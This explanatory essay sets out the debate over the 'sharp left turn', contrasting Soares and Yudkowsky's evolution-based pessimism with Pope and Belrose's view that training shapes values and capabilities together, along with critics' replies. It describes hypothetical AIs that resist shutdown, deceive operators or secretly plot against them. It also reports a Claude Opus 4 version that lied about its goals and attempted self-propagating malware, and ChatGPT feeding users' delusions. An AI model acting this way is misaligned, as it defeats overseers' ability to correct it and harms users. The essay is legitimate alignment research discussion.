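# Do the same data shape an AI's values and its capabilities? Pope and Belrose against the sharp left turn

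## The sharp left turn and the argument from evolution

The sharp left turn is a hypothetical event in which an AI system's abilities extend to fields far outside its training but its good behaviour does not. Nate Soares named the event in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) and predicted that it will happen. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, and both men think the outcome could be human extinction. The underlying question is whether skill and good conduct, which developers instil in the same system, must both carry over when that system meets something new. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, both machine learning researchers, dispute the pessimists' answer that they need not. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (April 2023) rejected the comparison with human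 evolution on which much of the case rests, and the joint essay "AI is easy to control" (November 2023) argued more broadly that developers can steer AI.

### How training works

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers build such a model in two stages. In pretraining they run the network over an enormous amount of text and compare its guess at each position with the token that really came next. The error there, or loss, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right token. A confident correct guess costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight w, how the loss L would change if that weight moved a little, and moves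 every weight a small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. Predicting text well requires some understanding of what the text is about, so over trillions of tokens the network learns facts, languages, programming and a good deal of reasoning.

After pretraining, the model continues text and makes a poor assistant. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the same weights using smaller sets of example conversations and feedback. To give feedback, people or automatic graders score the model's answers, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Much of a chatbot's manner, including its politeness and refusals, comes from this stage. Nobody writes a goal into the weights during either stage. The loss depends only on outputs, so two networks that give identical answers on every training example have identical losses, even if their internal computations differ.

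Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to help customers with broken routers. The model's capabilities are what it can do, such as finding the fault. Its values are what its behaviour aims at, which might be a working router or a high rating from the customer. Alignment is the match between those values and what the developers or users intend. Generalization is how the model behaves in situations that its training did not contain, and a distribution shift is a change between the training situations and later ones. The model would face such a shift if the company put it in charge of billing. Its capabilities or its values may carry over to the new job, and the dispute is about whether one can carry over without the other.

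### Soares's scenario

Soares guesses that some team will build a system that generalizes unusually well and masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, to the point where it could threaten the entire world more or less alone. It will probably get there without specific training in its most impressive feats. He cites humans as a precedent, because they reached the moon with brains that had evolved for other problems, without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He does not mean an AI that rewrites itself in ever faster rounds, though he allows that a turn could happen that way. Humans surpass the other animals without being able to redesign their own minds.

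He expects the system's alignment to prove shallow at the same time. To show how this could surprise competent people, he imagines a company called OpenMind. Its developers train AI systems in video games and simulations, and find that simple methods are enough to make them pursue objectives described in English. They train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for restraint. They also train them to answer moral dilemmas correctly. All of this works, and OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system goes through the sharp left turn. Its training to avoid a particular error of reasoning (persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely) still works well in the new domains, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to resist being switched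 off and to deceive its operators when that helps.

Soares thinks the lessons about capabilities would survive and those about values would not because good capabilities form something like an "attractor well", a state that systems tend to reach from many starting points. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully because the same simple logical structure underlies them, much as the same laws of arithmetic apply to every division of a bag of apples. That structure doesn't determine what the thinking is for, which Soares calls a free parameter. Skill at planning is equally useful for curing a disease and starting an epidemic, and he sees no comparable pull towards the developers' objective.

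So far, the argument explains only why alignment might fail to generalize along with capabilities. Soares adds that growing capability will damage the alignment already there. A system can achieve almost any objective more easily if it is still running, so one that reasons well about means will find reasons to avoid shutdown, and these conflict with a trained habit of accepting it. He expects the reasoning to override the habit, as correct arithmetic overrides a habitual mistake in sums. In a follow-up post, Soares separated three claims: the system slides into the "capabilities well", its alignment does not generalize as well, and the slide seems likely to break many alignment properties that the developers had secured. Only the third claim requires the assumption that the system pursues some objective persistently enough for its own survival to matter to that objective.

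Soares gives little argument for the sharpness of the turn, and says he is summarizing his point rather than arguing for it. He does draw on biology again, noting that although natural selection worked continuously, the arrival of humans put a sharp kink in measures such as the airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity that animals could reach. He also admits that his prediction is hard to test. He treats an AI's good answers to moral questions as almost no evidence against it. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he argues that this is no reason to think a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger for the sake of its genes. He concedes that, if he is right, people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind,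 and so perhaps could systems that pass certain thresholds of capability without a turn, although he cannot yet say which thresholds.

### Apes, humans and contraception

The argument relies mostly on a comparison with natural selection. Selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, directly or through relatives. It searches over genomes as gradient descent searches over weights, and in humans it produced a second optimizer, a brain that learns and plans within a single lifetime. Writers on alignment call the search process the outer optimizer and its product the inner optimizer. If evolution is the outer optimizer, fitness is its training target, and the question is what the brain ended up pursuing.

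Ancestral apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. They had no concept of fitness, so they could not have pursued it deliberately. But hunger and lust served fitness well in their environment, and an observer who scored only their behaviour would have judged them nicely aligned. Humans know what genes are and could work out which behaviour would spread their own, yet they have used that same intelligence to invent condoms. Yudkowsky had already drawn this contrast in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), where he described a creature that selection did not produce, one that would pursue fitness deliberately. It would eat because it had reasoned that food was necessary for reproduction, refuse candy once candy did harm, and have no interest in sex with birth control.

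The example depends on an asymmetry in human motivation. Soares observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not similarly eager to replace the pleasure of a good meal with a calculation of its reproductive value. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), he claims that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value, not that they are indifferent to having children. He also makes a claim he considers more controversial, that an AI whose objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness would not bring about a particularly good future.

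Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, adds that the link between human behaviour and fitness broke late in the human takeoff. By his rough estimate, the takeoff lasted 50,000 years. Farming came some 40,000 years in and did not immediately break the link. Contraception and other modern technology broke it in one fast burst near the end. A developer in evolution's position would therefore have seen reassuring data through most of the growth in capability. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this is a single data point, but he gives it great weight because he knows of no other observed case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence.

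### "Reality hits back"

Human evolution is a single case, but Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect the same result in AI. There is roughly one right answer about what the environment is like, and an AI with a wrong answer makes wrong predictions. In training, those errors raise the loss, and gradient descent corrects the belief or the faulty habit of reasoning behind it. Yudkowsky describes this as reality "hits back". Goals have no single right answer of this kind. If an AI's goal fits the intended one on every case in training but differs from it elsewhere, there is no error for training to correct.

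Let D be the set of situations that training covers, G the intended goal, and G′ a rival goal that calls for the same behaviour throughout D, as "earn a high rating" very nearly does for the router model. A system that pursues G and one that pursues G′ have the same loss on D, so the loss doesn't favour G. Outside D, the two goals call for different behaviour. A false belief that was harmless within D will also cause failed predictions and failed plans outside it, but a capable system has a reason to correct that belief whatever its goal. It has no such reason to correct G′, because it is succeeding by the standard of G′. Yudkowsky calls many goals "reflectively coherent", meaning that a system can examine such a goal with perfect clarity and find nothing to fix.

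*AGI Ruin* argues, for several reasons, that enlarging D to include the cases that matter will not solve the problem. Developers cannot let a system make real attempts to kill its operators and then assign a loss, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on the lesson to carry over to dangerous ones. Greater intelligence also shifts the distribution, because it gives the system new options and new ways of thinking. Even within D, the scores are unreliable, because an answer that fools the human rater scores as well as an honest one. Yudkowsky also thinks that general intelligence has a relatively simple core, which is why optimization can find it, and that alignment has no such core. He compares training a system to accept correction that conflicts with its objectives to teaching it arithmetic with the special exception that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold on familiar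 problems, but he expects it to break on new ones.

The analogy and the mechanism can succeed or fail independently. The analogy works only if natural selection and gradient descent are alike in the respects that made human drives drift away from fitness. The mechanism requires that the training data leave several goals open, that the training process have no strong tendency of its own to settle on the intended one, and that the system later meet situations where the difference matters. All of that could be true of neural networks even if evolution is a poor model of how developers train them. It is almost a matter of logic that many goals fit the same data. But whether training tends to pick the right one is an empirical question, and without the analogy Yudkowsky would lose his main evidence that it doesn't.

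### The restatement of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a general readership in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", uses the evolutionary story to warn against the intuition that selecting for friendly responses yields a friendly AI. Food is now more prominent in the story. On the Clearer Thinking podcast, Soares explained that the taste for sugar and fat led people to eat healthily in the ancestral environment but leads them to Oreos and Doritos now that they can manufacture them.

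The book's online supplement explains more fully how an AI could acquire the wrong drives. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that squirrels hoard nuts without any notion of winter because a hoarding instinct was much easier for selection to find than a brain that could plan for the cold, and squirrels had to survive the winter before any such brain existed. They expect gradient descent likewise to find whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour at once, and a smarter system to inherit the results. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, another page, suggests that an AI that learns to paint a barn red might end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks, and most likely a jumble of such things. Instead of condoms, the same page uses the example of sperm banks, which offer a man hundreds of offspring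 but aren't crowded with donors. It also reports an informal online poll in which about 49 percent of more than 1,500 respondents would not pay a dollar to have one of their chromosomes placed in each of a million children. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, with good reason, since the respondents were followers of Yudkowsky's answering a question about a "shady superbeing".

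The core of the argument is the same as in 2022, but some parts have changed. Soares's single free parameter has become a tangle of drives, and a change in the AI's intelligence or surroundings can upset their balance. The sudden leap matters less. The book divides AI development into a time "Before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and a time "After", when it would succeed if it tried. A passage of the supplement, which a commenter reproduced under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), compares the problem to testing a co-worker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. In the town the neighbours can still beat him up, so the test gives little evidence of what he would do with an army. On this version, even if capabilities grow smoothly, alignment must still carry over from conditions in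 which developers can test it to conditions in which a failed test is fatal. *AGI Ruin* already made this point, but in 2025 it has the role in the argument that the abruptness of the turn had for Soares in 2022.

Yudkowsky and Soares now also draw evidence from chatbots. *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists cases such as an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that lied about its goals and tried to write self-propagating malware. They put particular weight on long conversations in which ChatGPT fed users' delusions, because the same model describes such conduct as harmful when asked about it in the abstract. They take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendliness requires and still not act on it, though they allow that the model may simply lose access to the knowledge six hours into a conversation. In 2022 Soares mostly explained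 why good behaviour from such systems should reassure nobody, whereas he and Yudkowsky now count bad behaviour as support for the theory. The two positions are compatible if failures reveal more than successes do, and the supplement does call language models a noisy source of evidence whose lessons may not transfer to a superintelligence.

Language models learn from human writing, unlike the creatures that evolution produced. Yudkowsky and Soares grant in *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...* that this makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but they argue that it doesn't help much. They compare it to a million monkeys at typewriters, who are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with typing errors corrected, than the collected works of Shakespeare, but will still never produce that act. In their view, an AI learns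 the concepts of love and kindness from human text because it needs them to predict the next word, but it is far less likely to care about those things in exactly the way that people mean them.

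## Pope and Belrose's case that one training process shapes both

Pope accepts that human abilities jumped far beyond anything natural selection had produced before. But he attributes that jump to a peculiarity of how animals learn, one he thinks neural network training lacks. He therefore sees no reason to cite evolution when forecasting AI, even as an illustration. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, his April 2023 post won the $50,000 first prize in an essay contest held that year by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

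### Two levels of learning

In most animal species, brains make billions of small adjustments within each lifetime, while selection changes the mix of genes only slightly from one generation to the next. What an animal learns is lost when it dies, so only genes carry information forward, and the species accumulates knowledge only as fast as its genes change. Humans got around this through culture. Adults passed on part of what they knew, so each generation of children began with better "training data" than the last.

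Pope estimates how much difference this made. Suppose that a brain makes two updates a second, that a generation lasts 20 years and that evolution makes one update per generation. For each evolutionary update, a single brain then makes

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

updates of its own. If only one part in 10,000 of that learning enters the shared culture, the equivalent of about 126,000 updates survives, and Pope rounds this to culture moving 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

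Pope measured neither the two updates a second nor the one part in 10,000, though he means both to be cautious. The ratio also counts updates, so it measures progress only if a brain update adds about as much useful information as a generation of selection does. He thinks it probably adds more. Even if a generation of selection carried a thousand times as much information as a brain update, culture would still be about 126 times faster. The claim that this difference in speed explains the whole human sharp left turn is harder to accept. Pope says there is nothing else to explain, because individual brains improved smoothly and only the accumulation of knowledge across generations was sudden.

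AI developers put most of their computing power into one large run that adjusts the weights directly, instead of spreading it over millions of small learners and deleting each one, as evolution did. They do start every new model from scratch, which is a little like the death of a generation. But each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before, so discarding the earlier models loses little. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 percent as much as the latest one.

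Pope argues that to repeat evolution's result for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner optimizer whose training objective makes no mention of human values, give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer process, and let it run with no supervision. Human brains met all three conditions. They learn from prediction errors and from rewards such as pleasure, never from fitness, and natural selection does not correct a person who is learning the wrong lesson. Pope compares building such a system to fitting cars with landmines as hubcaps. The cars explode, but other carmakers have nothing to learn from that. Researchers have tried milder versions of nested training. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop than on the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost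 all of the inner loop.

Pope argues that contraception, the other half of the evolutionary argument, isn't an example of goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization happens when developers train a system in one environment and the same system then behaves badly in another. Modern humans each learned from birth in the modern environment, with modern rewards, rather than learning on the savannah and then moving to the city. Pope therefore treats ancient and modern people as separate training runs, in which fresh copies of one system learned from different data, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently.

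Genes mostly fix the starting point and the reward signals for a brain's learning, whereas gradient descent sets the weights that produce a network's behaviour. On this point, Pope's comparison of AI training to a brain's learning is closer than the comparison to evolution, even if one treats the genome as the trained system because it took shape in one environment and now operates in another.

### Sudden progress by other routes

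Pope still thinks that AI could improve suddenly. AI systems might contribute to AI research, with progress speeding up sharply once they contribute more than people do, or they might seek out new training data, for instance by running biological experiments in a very fast cycle. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human sharp left turn, because neither would release an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than its predecessor, and he notes that developers can study both in existing systems. He also expects the gains to be narrower. He thinks humans became good at so many things because science kept widening the data that each generation learned from, so an AI should not suddenly become general unless its data widens to match.

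Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capability, and predicts no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings. The techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the model, and constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites its own answers to fit written principles and then trains on them. The advances include a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and amount of data, and RETRO, a design that lets a model look up text. Pope expects a switch to RETRO to disrupt the settings that developers had found for human feedback, but thinks ordinary engineering would fix this. His main exception is techniques that depend on the details of a network's internal structure, which a new architecture may change.

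These were predictions, and Pope urged others to test them by choosing a pair at random and measuring the interference. His list also addresses whether developers can apply a technique to the next model while they still control its training, which is an easier question than Soares's. In Soares's scenario, the system's abilities jump after it has already been through alignment training. Several of the eleven advances, such as arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, only make models cheaper to train or run, which is very different from a sudden mastery of bioengineering.

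Pope considers AI that refines its own training data the riskier route. He argues that current models get their values and goal-directed behaviour much more from their data than from their architecture or training settings. He would expect almost no change in how nice a model is if its developer replaced Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, with a newer one called LION, but changing the data could matter a good deal. An AI that selects or writes its own data therefore also shapes its own values, and Pope warns of "strange feedback loops" that could move it away from values compatible with human ones.

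He still thinks the risk is manageable, because training a model to do X in situation Y mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. Current alignment techniques also work on models trained on an enormous variety of internet text, so a random portion of data is unlikely to ruin them. He also doubts that an AI could get far in a new field without gathering new data from it. He is less confident about indirect effects over many rounds, when models train on the output of earlier models, as they already do in constitutional AI. His rule about X and Y is also least reassuring where Soares expects trouble, since a jump in capability may bring situations that are not much like any in training.

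### "AI is easy to control"

The joint essay of November 2023 makes a broader and more confident case. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent, which they call "a tail risk worth considering". Steven Byrnes quotes the phrase in his critique, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Byrnes, an alignment researcher, expects advanced AI to learn more like a brain than like a language model. The main steps of the essay's argument can be pieced together from the passages that he and other readers quoted and from Pope and Belrose's replies.

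Belrose had presented the central idea two months earlier in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), and the essay reuses some of that text. Developers can read every weight in a network and use gradient descent to adjust the weights to improve any score they choose, which is called white-box optimization. Parents can't read a child's neurons or adjust a chosen synapse. They set examples, reward and punish, and sometimes the child does the opposite out of defiance. The term "white-box" caused some confusion. Soares objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Pope replied that the argument was about control and had almost nothing to do with understanding, and that it held even if the person using the optimizer had no idea how the system worked inside.

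Pope and Belrose apply the idea to an AI that is secretly planning to kill its operators. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, they argue that gradient descent will make such planning less likely, because it can dismantle the circuits behind the plot and reuse them to improve performance. Belrose had earlier reasoned that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and that plotting murder does nothing to earn better feedback.

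The update rule alone does not guarantee that training will dismantle the plot. Suppose that a weight w belongs to a circuit that has no effect on any training answer and would still have none after a small change to w. Then ∂L/∂w = 0, and gradient descent does not change w. For training to dismantle the plot, either repurposing its weights must lower the loss, or training must generally favour simplicity. Either may well be true of real networks. But a plot can also help keep the loss low, if the model gives good answers because it is waiting for an opportunity. The argument then depends on honest good conduct being the simpler solution.

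The essay lists other advantages developers have over parents and teachers. Developers control everything the AI sees. They can also run the same experiment many times and reset the AI's memory after each trial, so it cannot adapt to the tests.

Belrose cites the brain's reward system, which changes neural connections directly, as evidence that optimization from the inside can shape a mind. It reliably gives people empathy for their friends, parental instincts and a desire for revenge, using signals simple enough for the genome to encode. With AI, Belrose writes, "we are the innate reward system". This analogy compares an AI's training with a person's lifetime learning instead of with evolution's selection for fitness. People acquired the values that their reward systems predictably produce, even though they did not end up aligned with fitness. That is decent evidence that simple signals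 can instil stable drives, but weaker evidence that developers will get the drives they want, because the reward system also produces a desire for revenge, which few developers would choose.

Pope and Belrose also make a claim about the order in which a network learns things. In his reply to Soares, Pope describes human values as features that are easy to learn, internalize and connect to decision making. A feature is a property that a network represents internally and can use in its decisions. Pope concludes that as systems with greater learning capacity appear, an aligned one will come before one that could destroy civilization by itself. He rejects Soares's reading that the essay meant only that an AI will know what people want.

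Pope needs alignment to precede only the dangerous capabilities. This differs from the usual order of training, which Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) criticize in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, where developers align a model only after establishing its core capabilities. A network can plausibly represent kindness long before it can design a pathogen. It is harder to show that the network will also base its decisions on kindness, and Pope's reply asserts this without giving separate evidence.

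The essay argues that people can keep control up to superhuman AI because each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, a process that "can continue indefinitely". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who quoted this passage in the comments under Byrnes's post, thought this would work if each generation could make sure that the next was aligned in a fairly strong sense. Each handover would have to be very reliable. For example, if there are ten handovers and their chances of failure are independent, keeping the total risk to 1 percent requires keeping the risk of each handover to about 0.1 percent.

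Byrnes had asked Pope and Belrose to disavow the essay if powerful AI turned out to be unlike today's language models. Belrose refused, and said in the same comments that the case doesn't depend on such a resemblance and holds in a very wide range of scenarios, so long as developers use some kind of white-box optimization to align the system. But Belrose's own optimism had depended on gradual progress. In the September essay, Belrose attributed almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment to fast takeoff, in which AI improves too abruptly for anyone to notice bad behaviour and correct it. Belrose thought slow progress more likely, partly because a network's performance improves with diminishing returns as computing power grows. Pope went further in his April post, where he expected alignment techniques mostly to survive sudden jumps as well.

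### Origin, order and persistence

The case contains three claims, and any of them could be true while another is false.

| Claim | What it states | Where Pope and Belrose argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An AI's values and capabilities come from the same data and the same optimizer. | Pope's post, on data as the main source of values; the joint essay, on gradient descent reaching every circuit |
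| Order | An AI learns good values before it acquires dangerous abilities. | The joint essay, as Pope explained it to Soares |
| Persistence | Alignment survives jumps in capability. | Pope's post, on the 88 pairings and on self-refined data; the joint essay, on each generation helping to control the next |

Belrose also wrote that alignment and capabilities research are "almost inseparable", which is a different claim from Origin. Advances such as learning from human feedback make models both better behaved and more useful, so Belrose doubted that alignment research could flourish during a pause in capabilities research.

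Origin does not entail Persistence. The router model's skill and its aim come from the same conversations, whether it aims at working routers or at high ratings. If it is then put in charge of billing, it may be equally competent with either aim but behave well with only one. To get from Origin to Persistence, Pope and Belrose must add the premise that things a system learns together also generalize together. That is not generally true of people. A child who learns a language and table manners from the same parents at the same meals may keep only the language after leaving home.

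*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* disputes the premise for neural networks. It grants that training favours simple solutions, and that this helps a model that acts smart in training keep acting smart elsewhere, but it denies that this bias helps aligned behaviour to the same extent. On this view, the main obstacle is not that the AI will be confused about what its supervisors want.

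The shared origin of values and abilities still counts against one version of the sharp left turn, in which an AI gains new abilities while its values stay the same. If new abilities require new data, and data shape values, then values can change with each jump in ability. They may change for better or worse, which is why Pope worries most about an AI that chooses its own data. Learning good behaviour first doesn't settle the matter either. In Soares's OpenMind story, the systems learn to behave well before they become dangerous, and later lose that good behaviour.

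Persistence therefore needs its own argument. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, offered one in "Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities" (2024), which reverses Soares's ranking. Millidge observes that people can judge outcomes they could not bring about. A patient can tell that a drug has stopped the pain without knowing how to invent one. If AI is similar, its ability to tell which outcomes are good will extend further into unfamiliar situations than its ability to produce them, and it will be able to recognize a disaster before it can cause one. This helps only if the AI acts on its judgement, which Soares does not expect by default. The argument is also weaker where harm is hard to see, as when a drug that stops the pain slowly damages the patient's liver.

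## The replies and what Pope and Belrose answer

### Knowing and caring

Soares raises the same doubt about Pope and Belrose's essay in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, which he wrote after skimming the essay. He says nobody ever disputed that an AI will be able to work out what people want, and that the hard part is getting it to care.

He describes how an AI could learn to think like a human and still turn against its makers. Suppose developers had a record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts in many situations, and trained an AI to think as he did. The AI might apply those habits of thought to its own position. It would notice that it isn't human, that it thinks extremely fast, and that some alien beings (its developers) want to use it for their own purposes. Von Neumann in that position would sensibly ask what he wanted before helping them. The AI would ask too,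 and its answer would depend on its own motives. The example assumes that training can copy a way of thinking without copying the motives behind it. Pope denies this when he says that values are easy to build into decisions. But a commenter under Soares's post pointed out that the essay's examples were of an AI evaluating moral situations and grasping a simple moral rule, which are both kinds of knowledge.

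Another commenter asked what evidence of caring the pessimists would accept, short of a nearly complete understanding of a network's internals. GPT-4 does the tasks users ask it to do, which seemed to the commenter to show more than understanding. People usually infer that a stranger who helps them cares about them a little, though the stranger could be building a good reputation as part of a plan to gain power. The commenter granted that the evidence wasn't very strong.

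A model's helpfulness is strong evidence against the idea that it understands requests but has no tendency to carry them out. But helpfulness doesn't show whether the model's goal is working routers or high ratings, since both goals produce the same help in familiar situations. One participant therefore suggested testing models outside their training distribution.

A more sceptical commenter said that a good theoretical argument would also be enough, and gave an example. In a world too complicated for simple rules of thumb, parents that didn't care about their offspring would leave fewer descendants, so we should expect animals to care. The first commenter replied that this argument should work even better for AI, since the link between what developers select for and what a model ends up caring about is probably tighter. The sceptic answered that the argument only works while selection continues,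 whereas a capable AI can change its surroundings and the pressures on it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that safety depends mainly on an AI's readiness to reject rogue actions, and much less on whether it wants the same long-term future as people do. Someone can refuse to steal without having any opinion on how the economy should develop. Carlsmith thinks aiming for this readiness leaves much more room for error than aiming for shared long-term goals. Soares's objection still applies, though, because he expects a good reasoner to override habits like a trained refusal.

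### What evolution is evidence for

Pope had argued that once we know what caused the human leap, and that AI development lacks that cause, AI forecasters can learn nothing from evolution. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. He also argues that if civilization had instead developed through slow, steady gains over millions of years, and people had mostly pursued genetic fitness on purpose, it would seem crazy not to change our expectations about AI at all, so what actually happened must also be evidence.

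Pope's long rejoinder puts the dispute in terms of probabilities. Let F be the hypothesis that general features of optimization cause sharp left turns, and let H be the human one. On Pope's reading, Soares treats H as nearly certain if F is true and nearly impossible if F is false, which makes H powerful evidence for F. Pope thinks H was nearly certain either way, because evolution had been throwing away so much of what animals learned. By Bayes' rule,

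P(F | H) = P(H | F) · P(F) / [P(H | F) · P(F) + P(H | not F) · P(not F)]

Suppose P(H | F) is 1 and, for illustration, the probability of F starts at 20 percent. Observing H then raises it to about 96 percent if P(H | not F) is 1 percent, raises it to 33 percent if P(H | not F) is 50 percent, and leaves it unchanged if P(H | not F) is 100 percent. Mowshowitz needs only a modest rise, such as the one to 33 percent. He imagines a world without H. Pope answers that such a world is close to impossible and would contradict nearly all his models of how optimizers gain abilities. Mowshowitz accepts that if evolution's path was so overdetermined, there is no reason to cite it, and people should discuss the underlying mechanisms instead.

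The claim that the human leap was overdetermined depends on Pope's explanation of it, which the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit thinks is wrong. Pope says that what animals learned died with them until humans found a way to pass it on. Kulveit replies that passing on learned information is so useful that many ways of doing it evolved. Animals teach and imitate, mothers pass on chemical signals and microbes, and beavers leave dams to their offspring. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another do the same, which suggests a large capacity for copying. If monkeys had that capacity and the gains were as great as Pope says, it is odd that they went so long without making those gains.

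Kulveit suggests that the new thing may have been culture. Once ideas spread between brains faster than they died out, a second evolutionary search began, with ideas in place of genes, and it led to fire, symbolic language and trade. He imagines a fantasy world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes an ancestor 50 percent fitter. The ancestors could have ample capacity to pass on the spell but not know it, and everything would change once somebody stumbled on it. An AI might make a similar discovery, however well its developers preserve what earlier models learned. Most of the channels on Kulveit's list carry far less information than speech does, and a beaver's dam doesn't come with instructions for its offspring to build a better one, so Pope's account may need only repair, though it is no longer obvious that nothing else needs explaining.

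If Mowshowitz is right, Pope can't say that evolution provides no evidence, because the human leap makes a sharp turn in AI at least somewhat more likely. He can still say that AI training lacks the billionfold gap between inner and outer learning, so the same cause is unlikely to operate again. If Kulveit is right, Pope's argument is weakened further, because nobody can rule out a repetition of something they don't understand. Pope's account of contraception holds up under both criticisms, because it relies on modern people having learned from modern experience and not on the speed of culture. His suspicion of confident forecasts based on evolution also holds up, and Kulveit shares it. Neither criticism gives an independent reason to think an AI's alignment would fail during a leap. Mowshowitz believes that large enough advances will break alignment under every known technique, but the evidence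 from evolution alone can't establish that.

Mowshowitz finds even the account of contraception worrying. He reasons that if people's values depend on the data and conditions of their own lifetimes, an AI's values will depend on the details of its training, which developers keep changing. Pope was baffled and asked where else a system's alignment could come from. Mowshowitz doesn't dispute that it comes from training, but he concludes that success with one model is little evidence of success with the next.

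### Today's models and later ones

Thane Ruthenis takes that lesson much further in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). He argues that people use the word "AI" both for whatever current training methods produce and for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means something that models the world and plans towards goals as people do, but with inhuman processing power and values. He says the pessimists were always worried about AGI, and that the only known systems like it are humans and some groups of humans. Humans plot, deceive, reason their way to strange moral conclusions and fight bitterly over small differences in values. Ruthenis would put the burden of proof on anyone who says an equally general machine would be different.

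He agrees with the optimists about language models. He saw no hidden schemer in them, and thought developers could make them a thousand times larger with no risk of ending the world. But he took this as a sign that they weren't AGI, because in his view the same limit that makes them safe also keeps them from doing anything really interesting, such as inventing new fields of science on their own. He worries that a researcher could correctly conclude that current AI is safe, later make a small change to overcome some limitation, and not notice that the change also removed the reason it was safe.

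By late 2026, AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, which is well beyond what Ruthenis expected of language models. Models may be able to make great discoveries and stay safe, in which case he was wrong to treat the limit on what they can discover as the limit on how dangerous they can be. Or developers' changes since 2023 may have already moved AI out of the class he considered safe, and he gives no test for telling when that happens. In both cases, we can learn more about the systems he feared from current models than we could from the models that existed when he wrote.

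A commenter on Ruthenis's post proposed a middle case. Forward passes (single runs of the network, each producing one token) might stay too weak for plotting, while the model does its serious planning in text that people can read. The commenter gave this about a 15 percent chance of being true of the AI that automates research. Ruthenis conceded that his title might not be the most accurate, but mostly stood by it.

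Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, expects the most powerful AI to be like a brain, which changes as it thinks, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed while it works on an answer. A person can come up with an important idea about string theory while lying in bed, so controlling what such a mind sees gives little control over it. A person can also keep a secret desire for years without the brain's learning erasing it. And a system that keeps learning is no longer quite the one its developers tested once it has read the morning newspaper.

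Belrose replied in the comments that developers can stop such an AI's reasoning at any point, make it explain itself in words or restore an earlier version. They can also let it keep learning during the tests and see what happens. Belrose admitted that continual learning is less stable than ordinary training, but said the instability hurts capabilities as well as alignment, so pessimists need a specific argument that it will hurt alignment much more, and in ways developers couldn't notice during training and evaluation.

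Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects beliefs but not goals is half of that argument. If a model forgets how to diagnose faults, it fails at its job and its developers notice. But if its aim drifts from getting routers working to getting high ratings, it may still get excellent scores, so nothing in its ordinary work corrects the aim. Whether developers would notice the drift depends on whether their tests include situations where the two aims call for different behaviour.

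Kaj Sotala, another commenter, thought Byrnes had overstated the newspaper problem. He argued that someone who had watched a person for a year, with access to their thoughts and the power to reset their memory, would still predict them well the next morning. Byrnes agreed that a newspaper would probably do no harm, but thought the better comparison was how people's values change over years. He expects companies to want AIs that can learn any job, as the founder of a start-up has to, and nobody can test an AI in advance on everything it will learn.

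Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, accepts more of the essay. He agrees that evolution is a misleading analogy in many respects and that developers have advantages over parents. He is very optimistic about models not much smarter than the smartest people, but he worries about much smarter systems that behave well in the laboratory and are then deployed where nobody can easily monitor them. He is unsure which kind of system the essay is about.

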